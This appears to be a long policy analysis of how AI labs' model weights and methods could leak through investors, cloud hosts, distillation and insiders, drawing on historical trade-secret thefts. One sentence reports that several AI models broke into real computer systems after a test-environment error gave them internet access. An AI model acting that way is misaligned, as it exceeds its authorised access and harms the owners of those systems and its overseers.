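Large cloud providers can spend far more on security than a young lab. At a White House meeting in 2021, Microsoft promised $20 billion over five years and Google $10 billion. After the 2023 intrusion, Microsoft began the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide programme. By September 2024 it had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the programme, many times the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic at the time. Robert Joyce, a member of the Review Board, credited Microsoft with "significant effort" to improve its basic security (Joyce 2024, *Cyber Safety Review Board*).

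These companies also see attacks on a huge number of customers, so they may recognise a technique before it is used against a lab. They employ specialists in hardware and in foreign intelligence services whom a lab would struggle to hire. As investors, they have their own stake in the lab to protect.

The labs' own security failures suggest they need the help. Hackers entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took details of its technology, The New York Times reported the following year. In 2026, Anthropic left details of Mythos in a publicly accessible database and accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Several of its models later broke into real computer systems after a mistake in an outside company's test environment gave them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges "a failure of operational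 security". A former OpenAI engineer is in custody, accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. If the accusation is true, withholding secrets from investors would not have stopped the engineer.

But Microsoft's billions have to protect Windows, Office, Xbox and millions of customers, so only a small part goes to the machines that hold a lab's weights. A wealthy company can also have poor priorities. The Board found that Microsoft's corporate culture had "deprioritized" investment in security, and the escort arrangement came to light more than a year after the Board called for an overhaul.

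Even if everyone is vetted, the risk of theft grows with the number of people who can get at the weights. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each vetted person with access has a 1 in 100,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year. With 50 such people the yearly risk is 0.05%, but with 3,000 it is about 3%. To bring the risk back down to 0.05%, vetting would have to make each person 60 times less likely to steal them. A cloud provider that locks most of its technicians out of the weights therefore protects a lab better than one that only checks their backgrounds.

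The argument for large hosts is strongest for protection against hackers and careless mistakes, and weaker for protection against the host's own staff, whom the lab cannot choose or watch. A lab is probably safer with one or two well-run clouds than with data centres it built in a hurry. A third or fourth cloud may bring customers and computing power, but it is harder to justify on security grounds, because once the first host has taken over the work the lab did badly, each further copy of the weights mostly adds risk.

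### What evidence could settle it

Counting thefts won't settle this question for a long time. If three cloud providers had each held leading weights for three years without a theft, those nine custodian-years would still be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a theft risk as high as 28% a year at each provider. Showing that the risk was below 0.5% a year would take about 600 custodian-years without a theft, and even then a theft might have gone undetected.

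The leaks that did expose weights involved a different kind of custodian from a cloud host. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. In January 2024, the French lab Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of one of its older models. Both cases support the claim that extra copies mean extra risk, but the recipients were free to open the files, whereas a cloud host can lock its own staff out.

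Labs could learn much more from controlled tests. A lab could hire the same team of attackers, with the same time and budget, to try to steal a dummy model from its own machines and from each host's. If the team succeeded in a week at the lab but failed after three months at AWS, the lab should probably move more of its models to AWS. The opposite result would be a strong argument for moving models back to the lab's own machines. The test should include people playing a dishonest technician and a dishonest manager, because an attack from the internet alone would not test the risk from insiders, which worries critics of the hosts most.

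Labs and hosts could also publish how many people at each company can access readable weights, how many of them would have to cooperate in a theft, and how often someone has tried. Near misses are far more common than disasters, so counting them would give a usable estimate of the risk much sooner. But both labs and hosts have commercial reasons to keep quiet. The public knows as much as it does about Microsoft's stolen key because the Review Board could question the company, but the US government dismissed the Board's members in January 2025.

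## How access could spread capabilities to rivals and states

The damage from a leak depends on what got out and who received it. An investor could pass on a lab's weights, its methods or its models' outputs, and the recipient would need different resources to use each of them:

| What spreads | Computing power needed | Skill needed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | One server to run a copy, many more to serve the public | Engineers who can run a large model without the lab's help | The lab's own model, almost at once |
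| Methods | About as much as the lab's final training run, with fewer experiments | A strong research team | A comparable model some months later, and a better start on the next one |
| Outputs | Perhaps several times less than training without them | A team that can do its own large-scale training | An imitation, best at whatever the questions covered |

A one-terabyte model fits in the memory of a single server with eight leading AI chips. One server could not support a popular chatbot, but an intelligence service looking for software flaws would not need to serve millions of users. Training away the model's refusals would also take far less computing than the original training. Software may be a bigger obstacle than hardware, because a thief who had the weights but not the network's architecture or the inference code would have to work out both. Microsoft has rights to both for OpenAI's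 models.

Methods are most useful to a company that already has chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and argues that copied methods probably could not make up for the gap. Even a lab that learned a rival's methods on the day the rival launched a model would need perhaps three months for a new training run.

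Copying can be quick even when little information is public. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. An investor's engineer who had read the training code could skip many failed experiments, and Epoch AI finds that experiments take up most of a lab's computing budget. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could also afford the final training run, so a lab's methods would be more useful to them than to MiniMax.

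Distillation needs little data. About 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics contest. A distilled version with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing a lab needs several times over, though probably not tenfold.

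### Can a rival get enough by asking questions?

Outsiders can attempt distillation without an investor's help. If distillation works well enough, who has access to a lab's weights or code matters much less.

The US government's account of Chinese labs supports this objection. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies called this "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They also said that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure left out the cost of data obtained through distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The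 agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not allege that Beijing directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations.

The evidence that Chinese labs sent the queries is much stronger than the evidence of what they gained from them. In February, Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese labs had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. Measuring the benefit would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, puts the cost of such runs at hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS still infers that distillation works, because capable companies would be unlikely to put so much effort into it otherwise.

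Some people who train models are more sceptical of distillation. In *How distillation is used today* (August 2026), Nathan Lambert argued that distilled answers are mainly useful early in post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from a huge body of text. A lab then has "A TON of work" left, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from its successes. Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important as labs do more of this. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), Beren, who has distilled models at the AI company Zyphra, likewise attributes the real leaps to reinforcement learning.

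The agencies and Lambert also disagree about Claude Fable 5. The agencies listed it among 18 American models that Moonshot had distilled to train its Kimi models. Lambert thinks it came out too late to have affected Kimi K3, the latest of them.

Distillation also copies only what the questions draw out. *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (2026) writes the imitator's goal as:

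E[d(S(x), T(x))] ≤ ε, for questions x drawn from D

Here T(x) is the original model's answer to a question x, S(x) is the imitation's answer, and d measures how far apart they are. The imitator trains S until the average difference over a set of questions D falls below a small number ε. If D contains only programming questions, S may learn to program well without learning when T would refuse a dangerous request, and it may miss knowledge the questions don't cover. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that researchers often overlook such losses because they compare the two models on one main measure.

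In April 2026, the White House wrote that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (Defense One, 2026). Lebovic replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026) that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.AI's GLM 5.1. Both could be right, since a lab that starts with distilled answers can improve its model considerably through its own training.

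Anyone can also download models nearly as good as the best. Since January 2026, the most capable open-weight models (those whose developers publish the weights) have lagged the best closed ones by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Stealing a model that is already on sale might therefore gain a foreign state only a few months, although those months could matter a great deal if the model is unusually good at hacking.

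The objection is weaker for things that outsiders cannot get through queries. A Chinese lab cannot distil a model that OpenAI keeps for its own researchers, but Microsoft had rights to such models under the October 2025 terms. A Chinese lab also cannot reliably learn how Anthropic chose its training data by asking Claude. An investor with access to a running model could also record its full reasoning, which many American labs hide from customers. Lambert says answers without that reasoning are very hard to train on.

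Selling through an investor's cloud can also help outsiders distil a model unnoticed. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the request goes to AWS, which promises not to share prompts or answers with Anthropic. CNAS points out that Anthropic may therefore see little or nothing of a distillation campaign there. If a distiller spreads requests across several clouds, each company sees only a fraction of them.

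AWS can see these signals itself, but it sells many labs' models and doesn't depend on Claude staying ahead. Amazon's large stake in Anthropic does give AWS a reason to care that an ordinary reseller would lack. Even so, AWS may not look hard enough, since its privacy promises may also limit how its staff can use what they see.

### Routes outward from an investor

Secrets could spread first to the investor's own model teams. One cloud company in the FTC study planned to train models on its partner's outputs. Their benefits could then spread much further if the investor published the weights of the resulting model. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all publish the weights of some of their models. A method that improved one of those models would benefit everyone who downloaded the model, even if the method stayed secret.

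Subcontractors may repair an investor's servers or write its software. They often have no direct contract with the lab, so the lab has to rely on the investor to vet them. If a data centre is in a foreign country, the local government can also send police into the building while a server there holds readable weights.

A government could also order an investor to hand over what it knows. The lab would have trouble resisting the order if it never heard about it, and its contract with the investor would not override the law of the investor's own country. The order might still yield little if the investor receives only quarterly accounts, since it would have no weights or methods to hand over.

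Stakes in AI labs can also change hands. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, the Dubai property developer Hussain Sajwani bought some of its Anthropic shares for $50 million in 2024. He now values them at $3 billion, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. Buying shares does not by itself give someone access to a lab's code. The takeover of a company that hosts a lab's models is a greater concern, because the buyer also gets the machines, the staff and probably the contracts.

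### Money from the Gulf

MGX, an investment company in Abu Dhabi, owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The AI group G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala launched it in 2024, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), so the government would probably not need a court order to learn what MGX knows.

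MGX joined Anthropic's last two private funding rounds and invested in OpenAI in 2025, The National (2026) reports. It gained about $20 billion when Anthropic listed its shares, according to *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026). Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, so MGX probably owns roughly 2% of it.

Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, invested in Anthropic in September 2025, February 2026 and May 2026, according to Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) reported that Anthropic called the fund a "significant" investor in the first round. The size of its stake is not public.

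The Qatari fund also backed xAI in 2024, as did Oman's fund. Fortune reports that Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, invested $3 billion in xAI in February 2026, shortly before xAI merged with SpaceX, and that Humain now holds SpaceX shares.

None of these reports describes MGX or the Qatari fund as having a board seat, an observer or a right to technical information. If the funds have none of these, they look more like ordinary shareholders than like Microsoft at OpenAI. Anthropic's founders also control just over half the votes on general matters, which leaves a 2% shareholder with little formal power.

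MGX does have business interests in AI, however. It invests in data centres, and G42, one of its founders, builds them. In May 2025, G42 and OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a data centre in Abu Dhabi that G42 would build and OpenAI would operate with the software company Oracle. If OpenAI runs its leading models there, their weights will be in a building G42 owns, which would matter far more for security than the shares MGX holds.

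### When the US government reviews a small stake

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for national security risks. It can impose conditions on a deal, and the president can block one. Since 2020 it has been able to review stakes too small to give the investor control. According to the law firm Carter Ledyard, the company must work with critical technology, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data, and the foreign investor must get at least one of these:

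- access to the company's "material non‑public technical information"
- a seat on the board, an observer's seat, or the right to nominate someone to either
- involvement in the company's important decisions about its technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting its shares

A 1% stake with an observer's seat could therefore qualify, while a larger stake with no such rights might not. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Final CFIUS Regulations Are Effective Today* says the test also covers indirect investments, so a fund cannot avoid it just by investing through another fund. According to CustomsMobile, a website that republishes the regulations, they still contained the test's definitions in February 2026.

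For this purpose, technical information excludes figures on a company's financial performance. Qatar's fund could therefore receive Anthropic's revenue forecasts without meeting that part of the test, but a walkthrough of the training code might well meet it.

It is less certain that an AI lab works with critical technology in the legal sense. Gibson Dunn (2020), another law firm, explained that this category largely follows the government's export-control lists. If no export control covers a lab's weights or methods, the lab may fall outside the category. A lab with millions of American users could still qualify because of the personal data it holds.

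The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned in *Protecting U.S. Emerging Technology Companies from Investment by Foreign Threat Actors* (July 2024) that some foreign investors try to avoid these reviews by routing money through intermediaries or taking small stakes through other funds. Others ask for secret data as part of due diligence, the checks an investor makes before buying. One British company began transferring technology to a Chinese investor that had agreed to buy it, but the investor abandoned the purchase and left the company facing bankruptcy.

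If an investor takes a lab's data but doesn't invest, CFIUS has no investment to review. A lab raising tens of billions of dollars may talk to many funds that never invest, so it should decide what to show them before talks begin. NCSC recommends this, and also suggests checking whether an investor's home country can make the investor share data with its government.

The warning is weaker evidence of how often this happens. NCSC gave a few examples, almost all involving China, and acknowledged that some of the tactics are routine and legal. It offered no evidence about Gulf funds.

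### Export controls on weights and on access

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the first US export control on model weights. It covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies would have needed a licence to send them to most of the world, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

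The Commerce Department returned to the idea on 12 June 2026 without writing a general rule. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any export of its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered access by foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). US export law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the country as an export. The law firm called this kind of government control over models and access to them unprecedented. Anthropic had to withdraw both models from sale, although its customers had never received the weights.

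The export controls lasted 18 days. The Commerce Department first allowed Mythos 5 to go to approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June it dropped the licence requirement for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, later told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

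A lab therefore cannot assume that there will never be a rule. Cyber Security News reports that the department based the June letter partly on its power to control emerging technologies. CFIUS also treats technologies controlled under that power as critical, so a future order could both restrict exports of a model and make it easier for the government to review a foreign stake in its developer.

Very little of this law applies to Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Nvidia as investors. CFIUS reviews foreign investors, and all four companies are American. OpenAI exports nothing if it copies its weights from a server in Texas to a Microsoft server in Virginia. Export law would apply if Microsoft sent controlled weights abroad or let foreign staff see them, but with the June order lifted, few controls cover weights. Ordinary restrictions on embargoed countries and blacklisted companies probably still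 apply.

There are sensible reasons to treat domestic investors differently, but their access can still expose a lab to foreign theft. An American court can order Microsoft to return stolen files, prosecutors can charge its executives, and the US government already trusts Microsoft and Amazon with classified data. However, an American company can receive a lab's weights, training code and an observer's seat without a national security review of the deal. Foreign thieves can target the company's copy without owning a stake in it, as the hackers who obtained Microsoft's signing key did not need to own shares in Microsoft.

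## What other industries show about theft by insiders and partners

No investor is publicly known to have stolen an AI lab's weights or methods, so the best evidence of how a partner might do it comes from older industries. Courts and journalists have documented thefts by a nuclear subcontractor's engineer, a customer, people who worked for two suppliers, and a rival that hired its competitor's staff. None of these partners seems to have owned shares in its victim, so the cases, while good evidence of how partners get hold of secrets, are weak evidence of how a large shareholder would behave.

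### A nuclear subcontractor's engineer

In May 1972, the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan joined FDO, an engineering laboratory in Amsterdam. FDO was a subcontractor to the Dutch partner in Urenco, a European consortium that enriches uranium in centrifuges. These machines normally make fuel for power stations, but they can also make material for bombs. Khan visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week of starting work, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). He later translated German design documents for Urenco's newer centrifuges, which gave him a good reason to read them closely.

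In 1975, Khan's employer began to suspect his intentions and moved him to a different post, according to *Key Khan network middleman convicted* by Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade. Khan went on holiday to Pakistan and never came back. Dawn reports that Ruud Lubbers, then the Dutch economy minister, said decades later that he had heard about the theft in 1975, but that the CIA wanted to let Khan go and follow him.

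A Dutch court sentenced Khan, a former engineer at a subcontractor, in his absence to four years in prison in 1983. The charge concerned two letters asking a former colleague for details of centrifuge parts, according to Stop Wapenhandel. An appeals court overturned the conviction because of a procedural mistake. By then Pakistan was building centrifuges from a Urenco design, and Khan later helped supply the same type to Iran and Libya, and perhaps North Korea, according to Arms Control Wonk (2006).

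### A customer that recruited its supplier's employee

American Superconductor (AMSC), a Massachusetts company, sold technology that regulates the flow of electricity from wind turbines to the grid. The Chinese turbine maker Sinovel was once its largest customer (Raymond, 2018, *China’s Sinovel convicted in U.S. of trade-secret theft*). Sinovel could buy AMSC's products but had no right to the source code. In 2011 it recruited an AMSC employee in Austria, who took the code from the company's computers. IndustryWeek's *China Wind Turbine Maker Guilty of Stealing US Trade Secrets* reports that Sinovel could then stop ordering from AMSC.

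Sinovel used the stolen software in turbines in AMSC's home state. The local company it had commissioned to build them alerted the FBI, according to *Three Lessons from the Conviction of Sinovel Wind Group* (2018), by the law firm Duane Morris. The firm dates the discovery to 2013, but that is probably too late, since AMSC had already taken legal action against Sinovel in China in 2011.

A US jury convicted Sinovel in January 2018. According to the Worcester Business Journal, the judge found that AMSC had lost more than $550 million and imposed the maximum fine of $1.5 million, days after Sinovel agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million. The two payments came seven years after the theft and totaled about 11% of the loss. AMSC had meanwhile lost more than $1 billion in shareholder value and 700 jobs, according to Crowell Trade Secrets Trends (2018).

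### Suppliers with friends or engineers inside

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips for Nvidia and Apple. Chen Li-ming worked there before moving to the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells chipmaking machines to TSMC. According to the judge, Chen used friendships with former colleagues to get secrets about TSMC's advanced 2-nanometre process. IMPO's *Former Worker at TSMC Supplier Sentenced to 10 Years* reports that Chen photographed and copied the material and passed it on to help Tokyo Electron.

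TSMC's monitoring systems flagged unusual access to data in July 2025, according to the news site Parameter. Fortune (2025) reported in August that prosecutors had arrested six people and that Tokyo Electron had fired an employee in Taipei. In April 2026, a Taiwanese court sentenced an engineer named Chen to ten years in prison and three other engineers to between two and six years.

The court also fined Tokyo Electron's subsidiary NT$150 million (about $4.8 million) for failing to supervise its staff, according to The Online Citizen's *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer 10 years* (2026). Tokyo Electron maintains that no confidential data leaked, according to journalist Monica Chen's *TSMC 2nm leak case results in NT$150M fine for TEL*. The court's finding and the company's claim could both be true if the material never went beyond a few employees in Taiwan.

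Huawei's engineers had more direct access at T-Mobile, an American phone company that Huawei supplied with phones. T-Mobile let them into a laboratory where a robot called Tappy tested phones by touching their screens. Huawei wanted to build a similar robot. According to the Benton Institute's *T-Mobile is at the center of the DOJ's allegations against Huawei*, US prosecutors allege that the engineers secretly photographed Tappy, measured its parts and once took a piece away, despite having signed confidentiality agreements.

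Huawei told T-Mobile that two employees had acted alone and that it had fired them. According to WJCT's *A Robot Named ‘Tappy’*, prosecutors allege that the investigation report Huawei sent to support this claim contained false information. They also accuse Huawei of offering bonuses to workers who stole confidential information from other companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Telecommunications Device Manufacturer and its U.S. Affiliate Indicted*. In 2017, T-Mobile won $4.8 million in a civil lawsuit over the robot, but the award does not settle whether Huawei offered the bonuses. Huawei denied breaking US law.

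### A rival that hired the people who knew

US prosecutors accused United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese chip maker, of obtaining designs from Micron, an American maker of memory chips, and hiding the theft, according to Crowell Trade Secrets Trends. UMC had no partnership with Micron, but it had a manufacturing deal with Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company that wanted to produce memory. Prosecutors charged UMC, Fujian Jinhua and three people hired from Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary, according to OODA Loop. Taiwanese investigators had searched UMC's offices in 2017, after Micron complained.

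In October 2020, UMC admitted to one charge of receiving and keeping a stolen trade secret and accepted a $60 million fine. In return, according to UMC, prosecutors dropped other charges, including conspiracy to commit economic espionage. Earlier that year, a Taiwanese district court had sentenced three UMC employees to prison terms of four and a half to six and a half years, Wccftech reports.

*United Micro Pleads Guilty, Fined $60M For Micron IP Theft* (Atkins, 2020) reports that China's State Council had called the kind of technology stolen from Micron a "national economic priority". Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned company, stood to gain from the theft, but prosecutors never proved in court that it was responsible, and a US judge acquitted it in 2024.

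### Individual, company or state

A lab would defend itself differently against a lone employee, a partner's management and a state that recruits through a partner. In practice these threats are hard to tell apart, even years later and even for investigators who can seize documents.

| Case | Partner's role | Who was responsible, on the evidence | Nearest equivalent at an AI lab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
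| Khan and Urenco | Subcontractor | One employee, to the benefit of a state | A technician at a host's subcontractor |
| Sinovel and AMSC | Largest customer | The company, by a jury's verdict | An investor that recruits a lab's engineer to copy files |
| Tokyo Electron and TSMC | Equipment supplier | Individuals, with a fine for the employer | A chip maker's engineer with friends at the lab |
| UMC and Micron | Competitor | The company, by its own plea; the state's role is unproven | A rival lab that hires researchers |
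| Huawei and T-Mobile | Phone supplier | Disputed | An investor's engineers working inside the lab |

None of the five cases is proven to involve a state recruiting through a partner. Khan's comes closest in its effect, but he seems to have offered to help Pakistan after he already had the job. This gives a lab only limited reassurance, because Urenco's secrets reached a foreign government even though its subcontractor had no wish to help that government.

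Sinovel most resembles a strategic investor in its motive. It was a large company that relied on a smaller one for essential technology and wanted to stop paying for it. Microsoft also wanted to depend less on OpenAI, but unlike Sinovel, it had contractual rights to the technology. An investor with a generous licence has less reason to steal. Huawei is the better comparison for access, because its engineers had permission to enter the laboratory but exceeded what they were allowed to do there.

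Sinovel might still have profited from the theft if it had owned shares in AMSC. With a 14.6% stake, the same share that Amazon holds in Anthropic, a $1 billion fall in AMSC's value would have cost Sinovel $146 million. Prosecutors put AMSC's losses at more than $800 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sinovel Corporation and Three Individuals Charged in Wisconsin*, and much of that was business that Sinovel no longer gave it. Amazon's stake is worth far more, but so are the weights, so we cannot tell from the size of the stake alone how strongly it would deter a theft.

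Another difference is that none of these five partners had the complete secret on its own machines when the theft began. Sinovel had to find someone who could reach the code. Amazon already stores and runs Claude, which makes cloud investors like it more worrying.

### Counting partners among the thieves

A few vivid cases can't show how common such thefts are. CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has collected insider cases for many years. An early study by Weiland, Moore and colleagues (2010), in *Spotlight On*, examined "trusted business partners", outside people or organisations hired for a service that requires authorised access to the victim's data or systems. The institute's *Insider Threats Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019) updated the figures.

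Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers security breaches of every kind, including those by outsiders. Verizon gathers cases from almost a hundred contributors, such as police forces, insurers and investigation firms. It counts a breach only if someone unauthorised definitely obtained data. The three sources use different denominators:

| Source | Denominator | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
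| Weiland and colleagues | More than 300 insider cases | 45 involved trusted business partners, and 11 of those involved staff of a company providing an outsourced service |
| Software Engineering Institute, 2019 | Known malicious insiders in US cases (total not given) | 20% were trusted business partners |
| Verizon, third parties | More than 22,000 confirmed breaches | 48% involved a third party, up from 30% a year earlier |
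| Verizon, insiders | 22,345 breaches | 12% involved someone inside the victim organisation, including by mistake |
| Verizon, misuse of access | More than 22,000 confirmed breaches | 3% fell into the "privilege misuse" category |

The 48% is the share of breaches that involved a third party, often as the attacker's way in. Verizon's third-party category includes attacks through a flaw in a supplier's software, break-ins at a company that hosts the victim's data, and attacks through a supplier's connection to the victim's network. The theft of government email with Microsoft's stolen signing key would fit the second kind. Verizon counts a partner as the culprit only if the partner started the incident, and such breaches were uncommon.

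That supports the worry about a host's weak security more than the worry about its bad intentions. But Verizon's figures mostly concern ordinary crime. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until it pays, was involved in 48% of the breaches, and about a third of the breaches hit small and medium-sized businesses. Verizon counts a breach at a dentist's office the same as the theft of TSMC's newest process. It also began collecting more cases in bulk from public extortion campaigns, which could explain part of the fall in the insiders' share from 18% to 12%.

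CERT's data is more relevant but covers very few cases. Of the 11 cases involving outsourced services, nine were fraud and only two were theft of intellectual property. The other 34 cases involved contractors and temporary staff. Eight of these were theft of intellectual property, but most were sabotage, often by someone angry about losing a job or not getting one.

By 2019, staff of partner companies made up 59% of the insiders whom CERT classed as trusted business partners, or about 12% of all insiders in its collection, up from under 4% in 2010. CERT warns that its categories change over time, so the rise may not mean that partners have become more dangerous. These figures also don't show how likely a particular partner is to steal. To calculate that, CERT would need to know the total number of partnerships, including those without incidents.

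CERT's definition also excludes ordinary customers. Sinovel bought from AMSC and did not perform a service for it, so CERT would presumably classify that theft as the work of AMSC's own employee. If an investor persuaded a lab's researcher to copy a model, CERT might likewise count it in its statistics as an employee theft.

One of the two intellectual property cases has much in common with cloud hosting. A technology company's outside law firm hired a document-imaging business to copy trade secrets for a lawsuit. One of the business's overworked employees informally brought in a relative to help, and the relative posted the secrets online, causing a loss of about $25 million. The imaging business had a legitimate reason to hold the documents, but the victim did not know who was handling them. A lab that hosts its weights with a cloud provider faces the same problem if the provider's subcontractors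 bring in people of their own.

All these collections leave out thefts that nobody noticed, so they overrepresent careless thieves, who are easier to catch. Most of the incidents in CERT's collection led to legal action. The Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) also left out cases settled out of court, which is how a lab and its largest investor would probably want to end such a dispute.

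Foreign buyers are probably overrepresented among these cases too. According to the South China Morning Post, the Micron prosecution was the first under the Trump administration's "China Initiative", which prioritized trade-theft cases. In all five thefts, the likely beneficiary was in a different country from the victim. The lack of a famous case involving a large American investor is therefore only mildly reassuring.

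### Warnings that managers missed

Khan's transfer is an example of a common failure. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) drew lessons for nuclear security from armies, banks, intelligence agencies and other organisations. They found that managers often ignore obvious warnings because acting on them is a nuisance. In the US military, people call it "packaged for export" when an officer writes a good review of a poor performer so that another base will take them.

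Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage by insiders in which 97% of the culprits had worried their supervisors or colleagues beforehand. Such warnings can help a host decide whom to watch more closely, but they don't establish guilt. The 97% figure doesn't include the harmless employees who also worry their colleagues. If 5% of a host's 3,000 engineers behaved oddly in a given year, the host would have 150 people to investigate and perhaps no thieves among them.

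Warnings can also get lost between organisations. Before an army major killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009, two offices of a counterterrorism task force each wrongly believed the other was monitoring the major's messages to a known extremist. A lab and its cloud host could easily make the same mistake with a suspicious login, especially if the lab's staff can't see the host's logs and the host's staff don't know which transfers are normal for the lab.

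Many security plans for weights require two or more people to approve a copy. Bunn and Sagan support this kind of safeguard but warn against assuming that insiders won't work together. About 10% of the crimes in one collection they cite involved insiders conspiring. Northern Bank in Northern Ireland needed two managers to open its vault, and in 2004 thieves took two managers' families hostage and stole £26 million. A two-person rule would help even less against a host's executives, who could choose both people.

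Security tests can also fail. At Y-12, a US nuclear weapons site, the company that supplied the guards told them up to three weeks in advance which buildings mock attackers would target. The guards earned "outstanding" scores, and $2.2 million in bonuses followed. If a lab hired attackers to try to steal a dummy model from its host, it should keep the date from the host's security managers because they would want to pass.

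Bunn and Sagan chose their cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases cannot show how often the same weaknesses do no harm or how many thefts good procedures prevented. But several of these failures are cheap to fix, and a lab doesn't need to know exactly how common they are before fixing them.

### What carries over to model weights

Chen's method would not work for weights. If a photograph of a screen captured 5,000 characters, at one byte each, a thief would need 200 million photographs to copy a one-terabyte model. Photographs, letters to old colleagues, memory and notes like those Linwei Ding copied at Google are much better suited to stealing algorithmic secrets. A lab can also do more to protect weights than algorithmic secrets, since few people need to open the file and hardware can limit how quickly it can be transferred out.

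However, someone who got the weights out could use them more easily than Khan could use his designs. Pakistan had to buy or make thousands of precision parts, and it did not test a nuclear weapon until 1998, more than two decades after Khan left the Netherlands. As late as 2001, his university friend Henk Slebos sent 10,000 partly finished centrifuge bearings to Pakistan, according to Arms Control Wonk. Each shipment gave customs officers and intelligence agencies another chance to intervene. A thief who already has a suitable server needs no such shipments to run a stolen model, and the person who copies the file does not have to understand it.

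Sinovel's theft is closer to the theft of model weights, because software can be copied and put straight to use. But Sinovel recruited an AMSC employee who knew the code, then installed the software in turbines that other people could inspect. If an intelligence service ran a stolen model only on its own machines, the lab might never have a product to examine. T-Mobile could also notice that a piece of its robot was missing, whereas a lab whose weights were copied would still have them.

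Monitoring reportedly caught the TSMC thieves. TSMC controlled its own computers and could see who opened its files. A lab can do the same on its own machines, but when its model runs in an investor's data centre, the investor keeps many of the records that would reveal a theft.

The host also knows more about its own staff. The Software Engineering Institute describes a sabotage case in which a contractor dismissed a systems administrator on a Friday without telling the government agency whose servers the administrator managed. That weekend the administrator logged in and disabled a server, taking the agency's systems down for 12 hours. Weiland and colleagues recommend contracts that require partners to report breaches and the departure of key employees, and that restrict partners' use of subcontractors. A lab needs notice before an engineer leaves, because 12 hours is enough time to copy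 a one-terabyte model many times over a fast connection.

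## How start-ups guard against corporate investors, and whether the same protections suit AI labs

Start-ups took money from large companies in their own industries long before AI labs did. Business researchers, who call this corporate venture capital, have studied what the investing companies learn, when founders refuse the money and what happens when an investor also backs a rival. Their work is useful here because the partners in the best-known theft cases do not seem to have owned shares in their victims.

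### What the investing company learns

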